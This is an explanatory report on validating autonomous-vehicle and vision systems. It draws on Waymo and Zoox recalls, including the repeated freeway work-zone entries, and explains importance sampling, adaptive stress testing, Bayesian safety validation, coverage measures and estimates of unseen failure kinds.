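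The car had already detected the water, so a better flood detector would not have helped. The mistake was to treat slowing down as enough. Waymo's first remedy narrowed the operating domain, using weather information and maps to keep cars away from fast roads that were likely to flood, but it did not change how the cars responded to water. In May, Waymo also paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets. By October, it said it had fixed the problem.

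**Heavy smoke.** NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) describes an event on June 20, 2026, when smoke hid a fire scene that nobody had yet blocked off with cones. An empty Zoox car drove into the scene before it braked and tried to steer away, but nobody was hurt. Zoox told the regulator that its software might not detect and respond to heavy smoke, and updated the software in July.

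Zoox found no other event of this kind, which is unsurprising for a fleet of 105 cars. Other companies' cars had also driven into emergency scenes, and The Star's *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke* (2026) reports that the head of NHTSA wrote to the industry about multiple cases.

According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025), Zoox issued an earlier recall because a stopped car could lose track of a person lying right beside it and start moving again. Tests on single photographs would miss this failure because they can't show whether the system keeps detecting the person from one moment to the next.

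Waymo issued a recall in November 2026 after one of its cars was in a collision. The car had followed a police officer's directions, and then something briefly blocked its view of the officer. A human driver would normally remember that the officer was still there.

### Waymo's cars in closed freeway lanes

Waymo's trouble with freeway work zones is the clearest case of a failure returning after a fix. The company began carrying passengers on freeways in November 2025. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes what happened the following spring.

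On April 11, a Waymo car in Phoenix drove past signs for a closed ramp and into a planned work zone. Five more did the same on April 19. Waymo limited freeway driving until it had improved how the cars recognised and responded to closures. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove into a work zone between the cones that separated it from the next lane. Waymo stopped freeway rides the next day.

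Waymo's cars drove into freeway work zones 13 times on three days. The company said the software failed to recognise the work zone "and/or" gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. The report therefore does not show how many of the 13 cars failed to recognise the work zone and how many recognised it but drove in anyway.

More pictures of cones might help a car that misses them, but a car that recognises the cones and still drives between them needs a different rule for choosing between hazards. Waymo changed its software to address both problems and to make the cars slow down when they might be in a work zone. It began installing the new software on June 16 and resumed freeway driving from June 25. In September, it extended freeway rides to Austin.

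The incursions began again in the autumn. A later recall notice, quoted by Wilkins (2026) in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, lists at least eight between October 1 and November 6. On November 5, three cars entered an active work zone on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, a car on Interstate 280 tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic. Potter (2026), in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, describes video of an officer swerving in front of the car to slow it down.

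Waymo changed its software on November 6 to keep cars away from closed lanes. According to the notice Wilkins quotes, three cars entered a coned-off work zone a few days later. This may be a separate incident, or it may be the Burlingame one with a different date.

On November 11, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. It called them "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly entered places where people were working. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the DMV also said the corrective measures taken after May had not prevented the new incidents. Waymo must show that its cars can detect and respond to work zones and emergency vehicles before the DMV will consider lifting the ban.

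The ban applies only in California, but Waymo suspended its freeway rides everywhere on the same day, according to Kelety (2026), in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*. The company continued tests with specialists behind the wheel. On November 19, it filed the recall over police directions and another over closed freeway lanes. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, counts 4,488 affected vehicles. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that Waymo had finished the update for police directions but was still working on the one for closed lanes.

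The work zones varied. In Phoenix the cars passed signs at a ramp, and in the Bay Area they left an open lane and drove between cones. A fix that works on the recorded incidents can still fail at a work zone with a different layout. To test for this, Waymo would have to vary the signs, cones, lighting and surrounding traffic, and check both what the car detects and where it goes.

### A low crash rate and repeated failures

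Waymo's overall crash record is good despite these failures. The company claims its cars have 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers and 95% fewer serious ones.

Other evidence generally supports the claim that the cars crash less. *Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?* (Di Lillo, Gode and colleagues, 2024) compared insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles with claims against human drivers. Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims. The insurer Swiss Re provided the comparison data, but Waymo employees co-wrote the paper, so it is only partly independent. A Los Angeles Times analysis of federal data, cited in the newspaper's *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*, found that Waymo's crash rate per mile was falling, although accidents in Los Angeles had tripled in a year as the company added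 cars.

Raw crash counts can make a company's safety record look worse than it is. Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026) reports that Waymo cars were involved in 536 of the 572 autonomous-vehicle crashes recorded in California by November 19, 2026. The count includes crashes regardless of who caused them and isn't adjusted for how far each company's cars had driven, and Waymo has by far the largest driverless fleet.

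Waymo's crash rate does not reflect the work-zone failures, because the company reported no collisions or injuries in them. The two recalls together describe about 24 entries into closed lanes between April and November. At roughly 4 million miles a week, Waymo's cars would have driven about 120 million miles in that period. If every entry had injured somebody, Waymo's rate of crashes with injuries would have risen from 0.67 to about 0.87 per million miles, still 77% below the human rate. A fleet could therefore injure road workers repeatedly and still have a low average injury rate.

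This failure should also be measured by the share of closed work zones that the company's cars enter, rather than by entries per mile. Waymo's June filing gives only the number of entries. Thirteen entries would be a very high failure rate if the cars had encountered 100 closed work zones. The rate would be about one in 7,700 if they had encountered 100,000, though that might still be too high with people working on the road.

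The cars run the same software, so their failures tend to come in groups, and a single unusual closure can cause many of them. On one day in May, seven cars drove between the cones, a mistake that seven human drivers would probably not all have made. The 13 entries are therefore much weaker evidence about the failure rate than 13 entries at separate work zones would be.

A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 stalled many Waymo robotaxis at once. GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of an investigation by the magazine Fast Company, reports that Waymo had programmed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a junction where everyone stops and takes turns. Many of the cars instead froze and sent requests for help, and there were too few remote staff to answer. Cars stood still for two minutes or more almost 1,600 times that day, and people had to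 move about 60 of them by hand. One blocked an ambulance for 40 minutes. A stationary car rarely injures anyone directly, so judged by crash rate, most of this would look like safe driving.

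## Estimating how often a system fails from deliberately chosen tests

A search for failures deliberately picks hard tests, so the share of tests that fail is a poor guide to how often the system will fail in use. Testers can correct for this with importance sampling, in which they test hard cases more often than they occur in use, then weight the results to match the cases' true frequency. This can cut the number of tests needed from millions to thousands, but only if the testers already know roughly which kinds of scene cause failures and how often each kind occurs.

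### Finding a failure, finding the likeliest one, and estimating a probability

Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, separate three tasks:

- Falsification means finding any situation in which the system fails.
- Most-likely failure analysis means finding the failure that has the highest probability in real use.
- Failure probability estimation means working out how likely the system is to fail at all.

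A falsification search might find a failure in which a pedestrian sprints into the road, stops, and runs back. Engineers may learn little from this, because almost nobody does it. The most likely failure, which might involve a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked van, is more useful to know about. But it may still account for only a small part of the total risk, since thousands of less likely failures can add up to more.

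The number of failures a search finds doesn't show how often the system will fail in use. In *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023) tested a program that finds the runway in an aircraft's camera image. Their search produced 571 failures in 999 tests, or 57%, but they estimated that the program would fail only 0.58% of the time in use.

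### How importance sampling corrects the count

Let p(x) be the frequency of scene x in use, and r(x) the chance that the system fails on it. The failure probability P is then the sum over all scenes:

P = Σ p(x) · r(x)

A random test draws scenes according to p(x). In importance sampling, the tester draws them from a different distribution, q(x), called the proposal. Multiplying and dividing each term by q(x) leaves the sum unchanged:

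P = Σ q(x) · [p(x) / q(x)] · r(x)

This is an average over scenes drawn from q. The tester can therefore draw n scenes from q, set Cᵢ to 1 if the system fails on scene i and to 0 if it doesn't, and calculate:

estimate of P = (1/n) · Σ [p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)] · Cᵢ

The fraction p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ) is the weight of scene xᵢ. If night scenes are 50 times as common in the tests as on the road, each failure at night counts as one-fiftieth of a failure.

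The estimate is unbiased if q(x) is above zero wherever p(x) · r(x) is above zero, meaning that every scene that can occur and can cause a failure must have some chance of selection. If the tester never draws scenes with snow, the estimate leaves out failures in snow, and weighting the other scenes can't correct for this.

How many tests this takes depends on the proposal. For a relative standard error e, which is the typical size of the error as a fraction of P, the number is:

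n = [Σ p(x)² · r(x) / q(x) − P²] / (e² · P²)

With random tests, q equals p and the formula reduces to about 1/(e² · P). *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) gives the matching rule of thumb that measuring a failure probability of 10⁻ʳ to within 10% takes about 10ʳ⁺² random tests.

If a scene always produces the same result, as an image does with most classifiers, the ideal proposal draws only scenes on which the system fails, in proportion to how often they occur. The system would then fail every test, and the estimate would have no random error. Building this proposal requires already knowing the failure rate, so practical methods try to approximate the ideal proposal.

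### A worked example with obstacles on the road

Suppose that scenes with an obstacle make up 0.1% of driving and that the system fails on 1% of them. It fails on only one in 100 million ordinary scenes. The failure probability is:

P = 0.001 × 0.01 + 0.999 × 0.00000001 ≈ 0.00001

A relative standard error of 20% takes about 2.5 million random tests, which would contain about 25 failures.

Now suppose the tester makes half of the tests obstacle scenes. Each obstacle scene has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, and each ordinary scene has a weight of 0.999/0.5 = 1.998. The sum in the formula is:

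0.001² × 0.01 / 0.5 + 0.999² × 0.00000001 / 0.5 ≈ 0.00000004

Dividing by e² · P² gives about 10,000 tests, 1/250 of the original number. The system will fail in about 50 of the 5,000 obstacle scenes. The weights of those 50 scenes add up to 0.1, and dividing that sum by the 10,000 tests gives 0.00001, the correct failure rate.

The saving is much smaller if the system fails on one in a million ordinary scenes:

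| Failure rate on ordinary scenes | Random tests needed | Tests needed if half show obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 million | 2.5 million | 10,000 |
| 1 in a million | 2.3 million | 417,000 |

Ordinary scenes now cause about 9% of all failures. A failure on one of them has nearly 1,000 times the weight of a failure on an obstacle, so a few such failures can change the estimate a lot. The tester therefore needs many tests to average them out.

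A tester who runs only 10,000 tests usually can't tell which row of the table applies. Even in the second case, there is a 99.5% chance that none of the 5,000 ordinary scenes will fail. By the zero-failure formula, 5,000 tests without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 0.06%. If ordinary scenes failed at that rate, the true failure probability would be about 60 times the estimate. The 10,000 tests are enough only if the tester has other good evidence that ordinary scenes almost never cause failures.

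### Learning where to test from weaker versions

A tester who doesn't know where a system fails could train a program to predict its failures. But the program needs many examples of failure to learn from, and a reliable system produces very few. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) got their examples from versions of the same system from earlier in its training, when it failed more often.

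The experiments used agents, programs that choose a series of actions, in two simulators. One agent drove a car around a track and failed if the car hit a wall. The other had to keep a humanoid body standing and failed if the body fell. Neither agent was an image classifier. The driving agent received 15 numbers describing the car and the track, and the humanoid agent received 67 describing its body.

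For every training run, the researchers recorded the starting conditions, the stage of training, and whether the agent had failed. They then trained a neural network to predict the chance of failure from the starting conditions and stage of training. To find a failure of the finished agent, they drew 1,000 random tracks or 10,000 random poses, picked the one with the highest predicted chance of failure, and ran the agent on it. They repeated this until the agent failed. Predicting the chance of failure takes almost no computation compared with running the agent.

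To estimate the overall failure probability, they sampled starting conditions from a proposal distribution proportional to p(x) · √r(x), using the network's prediction in place of r(x), the unknown chance of failure from x. They drew each starting condition from p(x) and kept it with probability equal to the square root of that prediction. They proved that this proposal minimizes the estimate's random error if the predictions are exact.

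Drawing scenes in proportion to p(x) · r(x), without the square root, would find more failures but make the estimate no more precise than random testing. In the obstacle example, 99.9% of the tests would be obstacle scenes. Failures in ordinary scenes would then be very rare in the tests, but each would have a weight of about 1,000, so the tester would again need 2.5 million tests. The square-root rule gives almost exactly half obstacle scenes and half ordinary ones.

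| Runs of the agent needed | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| To find one failure, random tests (median) | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| To find one failure, with the predictor (median) | 5 | 33 |
| To estimate the failure probability, random tests | 11,000 | 510,000 |
| To estimate the failure probability, with the predictor | 750 | 15,000 |

The medians are over five agents of each kind. An estimate counted as successful if it was within a factor of three of the true value. The last two rows give the number of runs at which 95% of estimates succeeded.

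The predictor reduced the testing needed to find a failure by a factor of about 200 in driving and about 3,000 in humanoid control. The factors for estimating the failure probability were only about 15 in driving and 34 in humanoid control, because an estimate has to cover every kind of failure, while a search can stop at the first one.

Random testing can also fail to show which of several systems is most reliable. Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of the humanoid agent, and 36 of them never failed in the random tests. With the predictor, the researchers picked a version more than three times as reliable as the one chosen by random testing.

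This assumes that weaker versions fail in ways similar or related to how the finished version fails. That is plausible for versions from the same training run, and the results support it for these two tasks, but it is less safe after a design change. For example, a predictor trained on Waymo's earlier software would have had no examples of the school bus failures that began with the August 2025 release.

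If the predictor wrongly rates some situations as safe, the tester will rarely choose them and will often underestimate the failure probability. Uesato and colleagues could check for this because they had also run millions of random tests in simulators, but a company testing real cars couldn't afford that many. Uesato and colleagues suggest running random tests alongside the chosen ones and using the estimate from the random tests if they include several failures. This at worst doubles the number of tests.

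### Searching for the likeliest failure

Adaptive stress testing (AST) addresses the second of Corso and colleagues' tasks. A learning program disturbs the simulation step by step, for example by adding errors to the position that a car's sensors report. It gets a penalty if the run ends without a failure. At each step before the end, it also gets a reward equal to the logarithm of the disturbance's probability, so less likely disturbances earn a lower reward.

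Adding logarithms amounts to multiplying probabilities. Suppose one crash requires a single sensor error with a probability of 1 in 10,000, and another requires three smaller errors in a row, each with a probability of 1 in 10. The rewards are −9.2 for the first crash and 3 × −2.3 = −6.9 for the second. AST ranks the second crash higher because its probability is 1 in 1,000.

*Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) describes using the method on prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots how to avoid other aircraft. The method searched for the most likely ways for two or three aircraft to have a near mid-air collision, which *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) defines as passing within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally. The researchers reported the cases they found to the ACAS X developers while the system was still in development.

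In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) applied AST to the planning software of a commercial self-driving truck. In their simulation, another vehicle cut in front of the truck while noise distorted the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. Random noise caused no collisions in 2,000 runs. After training on 1,000 runs, AST caused a collision in 94.6% of 300 runs.

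Warner and colleagues also tried diffusion-based failure sampling (DiFS), which trains a generator to produce noise. Each round of training keeps only the noise that brought the vehicles closest together. DiFS caused nine collisions in 300 runs. The truck could not have braked hard enough to avoid four of the collisions, and they blame the planner for the other five.

AST's much higher count doesn't make it the better method here, because its failures tended to follow a single pattern and required far less likely noise than DiFS's did, even though AST is meant to find the most likely failure. The average log-probability was −2,870 for AST's collisions and −1,491 for DiFS's. These totals also depend on how long each run lasted, but the gap is enormous, since each unit is a factor of about 2.7 in probability.

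The 2,000 random runs show only that the truck's failure probability is below about 0.15% in this scenario with the assumed noise. Neither collision rate is that probability. Warner and colleagues treated their noise model as a specification instead of measuring a real sensor's noise. They argued that a truck whose sensors meet the specification should be at least as safe as the tests suggest. This is a sensible way to avoid measuring every sensor, but the model scores the error at each moment separately, while a real vision system can make the same mistake for several seconds. A run of errors in the same direction could therefore be much more common on the road than the model implies.

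### Bayesian safety validation of a runway detector

Bayesian safety validation, a method from Moss and colleagues, covers all three tasks. It predicts where a system will fail using a Gaussian process, as in the search over lamp and camera settings. Moss and colleagues applied it to the runway detector, using images from a flight simulator. The aircraft's angle of descent and its distance from the runway determined each image. A missed runway counted as a failure.

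Each round of the search runs three tests:

1. One where the prediction is most uncertain, to look for new kinds of failure.
2. One on the predicted boundary between success and failure, to locate it more exactly.
3. One drawn from the region where the system will probably fail, with likelier settings drawn more often.

After 333 rounds, the researchers laid a grid of 500 by 500 points over the two parameters. They added up the frequencies of all the points where the Gaussian process predicted a failure and divided the sum by the total for the whole grid. This gave a failure probability of 0.58%, and the estimate had settled after just over 400 tests.

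All three kinds of test are needed. On an artificial problem with two separate failure regions and a known failure rate, the estimate was off by 94% when the search tested only the boundary, and by 3.6% when it used all three. A search that concentrates on the first failure region it finds can miss the other.

The final estimate uses predicted failures, so its accuracy depends on the accuracy of those predictions. On three artificial problems, the method came within 1% of the true value, but Moss and colleagues had no true value for the runway detector. They could have estimated it with fairly little computation, since at a failure probability of 0.58%, about 4,300 random simulated images give a relative standard error of 20%. The method's advantage would be much larger for a rarer failure, where this check would take too many simulations to be practical.

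The two-parameter test also leaves out most of what makes a runway hard to see. Moss and colleagues suggest adding weather, time of day, aircraft roll and different airports. Each addition multiplies the size of the grid and makes the failure regions harder to map.

### Adversarial drivers at selected moments

A drive involves far too many vehicles and decisions to put on a grid. Feng, Sun and colleagues dealt with this in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023). They built simulated traffic from records of real driving and trained the vehicles around the one being tested to make dangerous moves at selected moments. Those vehicles drove normally the rest of the time.

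The weights work as before. Suppose a driver would cut in at a certain moment with probability 1 in 10,000, and the test raises this to 1 in 10. A crash that follows counts as one-thousandth of a crash. If several such moves led to the crash, the tester multiplies their weights.

Dangerous moments are so rare that an ordinary learning program gets almost no useful examples. Feng and colleagues removed the harmless moments from the training data, discarding 99.3% of all steps in one experiment. Training then succeeded, although it had failed on the full data.

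In their basic experiment, a simulated car drove 400 metres on a two-lane highway. The crash rate was 0.00000016 per test in normal traffic and 0.0032 in adversarial traffic, about 20,000 times higher. After weighting, the rate from adversarial traffic agreed with the rate from normal traffic within the precision of the experiment. Reaching the required precision took 190 million tests in normal traffic and an average of 91,000 in adversarial traffic, about 2,100 times fewer.

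The number of tests fell by a much smaller factor than the crash rate rose because the weights are unequal. A few crashes with large weights can dominate the estimate, so adversarial testing needs more crashes to reach the same precision. At these rates, 190 million normal tests contain about 30 crashes, while 91,000 adversarial tests contain about 290.

Producing more crashes in testing can make the estimated crash rate less accurate. In one variant, the traffic learned from data it had generated. The crash rate rose during training, but the finished environment underestimated the car's true crash rate.

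Feng and colleagues also tested a real car on two tracks, surrounded by virtual vehicles. They report that, across their experiments, the method was between 1,000 and 100,000 times faster than testing in normal traffic. They call the results unbiased, meaning that on average they match the results from their simulated normal traffic. If real drivers behave differently from the simulated ones, the method and the simulated normal traffic will both give estimates that are wrong by the same amount.

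### When the proposal misses some of the failures

A proposal can meet the condition for an unbiased result and still sample some failures so rarely that no test of practical size includes them. Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024) show this in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*. One of their test systems balances a pendulum that can fall left or right, with a failure probability of about 1 in 50,000.

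Delecki and colleagues compared several methods, each with 50,000 simulations per trial. The cross-entropy method, which repeatedly adjusts its proposal towards the failures it has found, ended up pushing the pendulum in only one direction. It underestimated the failure probability by 54% on average, but its estimates varied so little between trials that they looked precise. Estimates from random tests varied far more, as expected when 50,000 tests contain about one failure. Delecki and colleagues' method, which changes the disturbance according to the current state of the system, found both kinds of fall, and its estimates were 4% too low on average.

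*Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) reports a similar problem with three failure regions. A proposal that gave very little probability to distant scenes missed the third region and produced a biased estimate. A proposal with heavier tails, which draws distant scenes more often, did better.

A simple precaution is to draw a tenth of the tests at random from the true distribution. No scene can then have a weight above 10, so even with a bad proposal, the method needs at most about ten times as many tests as random testing. A small set of tests may still miss a very rare failure.

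*Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) proposes an estimator with a margin of error and a confidence level for a limited number of tests. This is better than a standard error calculated from the failures in the sample, which can look small because the sample missed a region of failures.

### Applying the method to camera images

Most of these experiments bypass the camera. Warner and colleagues' truck planner, for example, received positions with noise added, so their results show how the truck responds to errors of an assumed size, but not how often a camera and its vision model would make such errors. Moss and colleagues' runway detector is the only one of these systems that interpreted images, and all its images came from a simulator.

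In principle, importance sampling works for any vision model if the tester describes the images by scene parameters, as in the graphics searches. p(x) is then the frequency of a lighting level or camera angle, which people can measure, unlike the frequency of one exact arrangement of pixels.

Testers can also apply the method to real photographs, where the main cost is labelling. Suppose a company has ten million randomly recorded street images and can afford to label 10,000. An older version of its detector gives unstable answers on 1% of the ten million. The current detector is wrong on 5% of those unstable images and on one in 10,000 of the rest, though the company doesn't know this yet.

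Labelling 10,000 randomly chosen images will turn up about six errors, which gives an estimated error rate with a relative standard error of 41%. If half of the labelled images come from the doubtful group instead, the relative standard error falls to 24%. Random sampling would need about 29,000 labels to match that. The saving is useful but far smaller than the thousandfold gains in simulated traffic, because a sixth of the errors are in images that the older detector handled without trouble.

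Several methods for rare events need a score for how close each test came to failure, such as the distance between two vehicles. A misread image has no obvious score of this kind, so *SCARCE* (2026) learns one from a network's internal representations. The version that worked best on handwritten digits did worse on a language model, so a tester would probably have to choose and check the score again for each new kind of system.

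### The frequency of rare scenes must be known

The main weakness of importance sampling is that the tester has to supply p(x). In the obstacle example, the tests measure how often the system fails when there is an obstacle, but they can't show how often obstacles occur. If obstacle scenes make up 0.3% of driving instead of the assumed 0.1%, the true failure probability is about three times the estimate. More tests would reduce the standard error but wouldn't correct this mistake.

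Researchers often have to guess these frequencies. Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020) write in *Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation through Dynamic Programming and Scene Decomposition* that real driving data should determine them. Without such data, they assumed that another driver would suddenly accelerate hard with a probability of 1 in 1,000 at each 0.18-second step, or about once every three minutes. Errors in such guesses multiply, so if a crash requires two independent actions and each is three times as likely as assumed, the crash is nine times as likely as estimated.

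Small changes in the assumed distribution of conditions matter most for extreme conditions. Moss and colleagues assumed that descent angles follow a bell curve centered on 3 degrees with a standard deviation of 0.5 degrees. If a detector failed at every angle above 4.5 degrees and at no other angle, it would fail on about one approach in 740. With a standard deviation of 0.6 degrees, it would fail on about one in 160. Moss and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate depends largely on the assumed distribution and recommend learning the frequencies from flight data.

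It is easier to measure how often a scene occurs than to measure directly how often the system fails. In the obstacle example, obstacles are 100 times as common as the failures they cause. A record of 100,000 independent scenes would contain about 100 obstacles, enough to estimate their frequency to within about 10%. Combined with a 20% error from the tests, this gives a total error of about 22%. For a scene that occurs once in a million, the same precision would require 100 million scenes, which only a large fleet could record.

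Somebody also has to recognise the rare scenes in the recordings. If a company counts obstacles with its own vision system, it will miss many that the system can't detect, which are the ones that cause failures. The company needs another way to count them, such as lidar or a sample of images that people have labelled.

Frequencies also vary by place and season. Records from a dry city would give flooded roads almost no weight, so the estimated failure rate would be too low for a city like San Antonio. If the original tests included enough floods, the company wouldn't have to repeat them in San Antonio. It could measure how often floods occur there and reweight the existing results.

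## What a search for failures can show before release

If a search finds failures before release, the developer usually retrains the model on them and then has to check whether retraining fixed the whole failure mode or only the errors on the images in the search. If the search finds nothing, the developer has to judge how thorough the search was.

### Whether retraining fixes more than the tested images

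Suppose a search finds 200 images in which a detector misses a child beside a parked van, and the developer adds them to the training set. The retrained detector may find all 200 children only because it has memorised the images, so the developer needs to test it on new images of children beside parked vans. If the original detector missed 40% of such children and the retrained one finds all 60 in a new set of images, the zero-failure formula gives an upper bound of about 5% on the new miss rate in that situation.

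When Alcorn and colleagues retrained AlexNet, it improved greatly on the objects used in the retraining but only slightly on others. Without a test on those other objects, the retraining would have looked like a success.

The retrained model may also have new weak points. Finding them takes a fresh search, which can still miss some. Fresh searches against Nugent and Deng's retrained networks found smaller worst-case errors than searches against networks trained on random scenes. For one task, however, they missed scenes, found by searches against other networks, that caused much larger errors. A developer should therefore also test the retrained model on the worst scenes found for other models and for its own earlier versions.

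Retraining can make results on ordinary scenes slightly worse, as it did in Nugent and Deng's experiments. Suppose children beside vans appear in one scene in 10,000, and retraining cuts the miss rate in those scenes from 40% to 5%. That prevents 3.5 errors per 100,000 scenes. If the error rate on all other scenes rises from 1.00% to 1.01%, the retrained detector makes 10 extra errors per 100,000 scenes. Retraining is still worthwhile if missing a child is more than about three times as bad as an ordinary error.

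Such a small rise is hard to detect. With a separate random sample for each version, measuring the difference to within 0.01 percentage points would take about 7.6 million images per version. Testing both versions on the same images takes fewer, because the tester only has to compare the images on which their answers differ.

A fix can also pass its tests and then fail in a slightly different situation. Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes again after the company changed its software to prevent that.

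### What it is worth to find nothing

Corso and colleagues describe two grounds for calling a system safe. One is that its failure probability is below an acceptable limit, and showing this requires knowing how often each kind of scene occurs. The other is that a search has found no failure after adequately exploring the possible disturbances, which depends on what counts as adequate.

Formal verification can prove mathematically that a system meets a requirement for every allowed input, and researchers have done this for small neural networks. Corso and colleagues note that networks with millions or billions of parameters are generally too large to verify this way, so a tester can only sample their behaviour.

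One way to judge a search is to plant faults and count how many it finds. Let s be the share it finds, and let a be the probability, before the search, that the system has a serious failure mode. If the search finds nothing, the probability that the system has one anyway is:

a(1 − s) / [a(1 − s) + (1 − a)]

Suppose there is a 50% chance that a system has a serious fault, and a search finds nothing. Domino found 36% of the slices (groups of inputs on which a model does badly) that its makers had planted. A search with that success rate would lower the chance of a fault only to 39%, while one that finds 90% of planted faults would lower it to 9%. Both results are probably optimistic, because testers can plant only faults they have thought of, and real ones are likely to be harder to find.

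### Neuron coverage

Software engineers often judge a test by its code coverage, the share of a program's lines that the test runs. *Towards Understanding Deep Learning Model in Image Recognition via Coverage Test* (2025) explains that a test that runs more statements is more likely to reveal a problem in one of them. Code coverage is of little use for judging tests of a neural network, because the network runs nearly the same code for every image. Images differ in how strongly each neuron, one of the network's small computing units, responds to them.

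*DeepXplore* (2017) therefore introduced neuron coverage. A neuron counts as covered if its output exceeds a threshold t for at least one test image:

neuron coverage = covered neurons / all neurons

Here is an invented network with four neurons and a threshold of 0.25:

| Test image | Neuron A | Neuron B | Neuron C | Neuron D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult by day | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Cyclist by day | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

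The adult activates A and C, and the cyclist activates B and C. Coverage is 75%, so the tester might look for an image that activates D.

In *DeepXplore*'s experiments, the 10,000 images in a standard test set of handwritten digits covered only 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the neurons in three networks. The paper concludes that neuron coverage measures the thoroughness of a test much better than code coverage does. This comparison shows little, because almost any image runs most of the code.

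Later measures are stricter. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes one that divides each neuron's range of outputs on the training data into k sections and counts how many the test reaches. Another counts outputs outside that range, on the assumption that these are unusual cases.

High coverage is useful only if it correlates with finding more failures or having a more reliable model. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reports that coverage has only a limited link with robustness, which is a model's ability to keep giving the right answer when someone changes the input slightly.

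This is unsurprising, because a network's answer depends on how its neurons respond together, while these measures mostly count neurons one at a time. A network with 1,000 neurons that are each either on or off has about 10³⁰¹ possible patterns. Two images that each activated a different half of the neurons would cover all of them, even if neither image showed a child or a dark road. High neuron coverage is therefore poor evidence that a system is ready for release, though low coverage may give a tester ideas for further tests.

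### Covering combinations of scene settings

Testers can also measure coverage by what the images show. This is easier to interpret, because if a combination such as "child, at night" is missing, the tester knows which scene to add.

Suppose ten factors describe a scene, such as the weather and the height of the camera, and each has five values. There are 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, possible scenes. The number of pairs of values from different factors is much smaller:

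(10 × 9 / 2) × (5 × 5) = 45 × 25 = 1,125

Each scene contains 45 of these pairs, one for each combination of two factors. Covering all 1,125 pairs therefore takes at least 25 scenes, and in practice it takes a few dozen well-chosen ones. If the scenes were chosen at random, 100 of them would still miss about 19 pairs.

Some failures occur only when three conditions are present at once, and there are 15,000 combinations of three values. A set of 40 scenes can include at most 4,800 of them, less than a third, even if it covers every pair of values.

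Covering a combination once also doesn't show that the system handles it. If a detector misses 10% of children at night, it will find the child in a single test scene nine times out of ten. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one miss, the tester needs 29 such scenes.

Coverage of 100% refers only to the listed factors. If nobody listed standing water, a test can cover every pair without showing a flooded road.

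### Estimating the chance of a new kind of failure

The failures a test finds can give some idea of how many kinds it has missed. If the same few kinds keep turning up, there are probably not many others, but if most kinds have turned up only once, there are probably many more.

The Good-Turing estimate puts a number on this. If f₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once in n random scenes, then:

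chance that the next scene shows a new kind ≈ f₁ / n

Suppose a system shows 40 kinds of failure in 10,000 random scenes, and 12 of those kinds appear exactly once. The chance that the next random scene shows a new kind of failure is about 12/10,000, or 0.12%.

To see why, imagine shuffling the 10,000 scenes and looking at the last one. It would show a new kind of failure only if no other scene had shown that kind. This is true of 12 scenes, so the chance is 12 in 10,000. The next scene from the same source should have about the same chance of showing a new kind of failure.

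The estimate is uncertain because it is based on so few failures. If another six kinds appeared exactly twice, an approximate 95% range would be 0.02% to 0.22%. The estimate also depends on how finely the tester divides failures into kinds. Treating a child in red and a child in blue as different kinds would probably increase the number of kinds seen only once. If the test finds no failures, the formula gives zero, which is far too optimistic. The zero-failure formula is the right one in that case, and gives an upper limit of 0.03%.

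In *STADS* (2018), the software researcher Marcel Böhme applies methods that ecologists use for counting species to software fuzzing. One of them, the Chao1 estimator, estimates the number of unseen kinds from the kinds seen once and twice (f₂):

unseen kinds ≈ f₁² / (2f₂) = 144 / 12 = 12

A related formula predicts that testing another 10,000 random scenes would reveal seven or eight of the 12 unseen kinds of failure and lower the chance of finding a new kind in the next scene to about 0.04%. A developer can use this prediction to help decide whether more testing is worthwhile.

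### Why an adaptive search breaks the estimate

Most methods in *STADS* assume that the chance of generating each kind of input stays roughly the same throughout the test. An adaptive search changes those chances. Suppose that after finding each new kind of failure, a search tries 20 similar scenes and produces the same failure several more times. No kind of failure will then have appeared exactly once, so the formula will give a zero chance of finding a new one, even if the search has covered only a small part of the space.

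Böhme's study also examines how large this bias is in fuzzers that learn from their results, and how to correct it. A simpler precaution for vision testers is to keep a separate set of random scenes and calculate the estimate from that set alone. The adaptive search can then find as many failures as possible without affecting the estimate.

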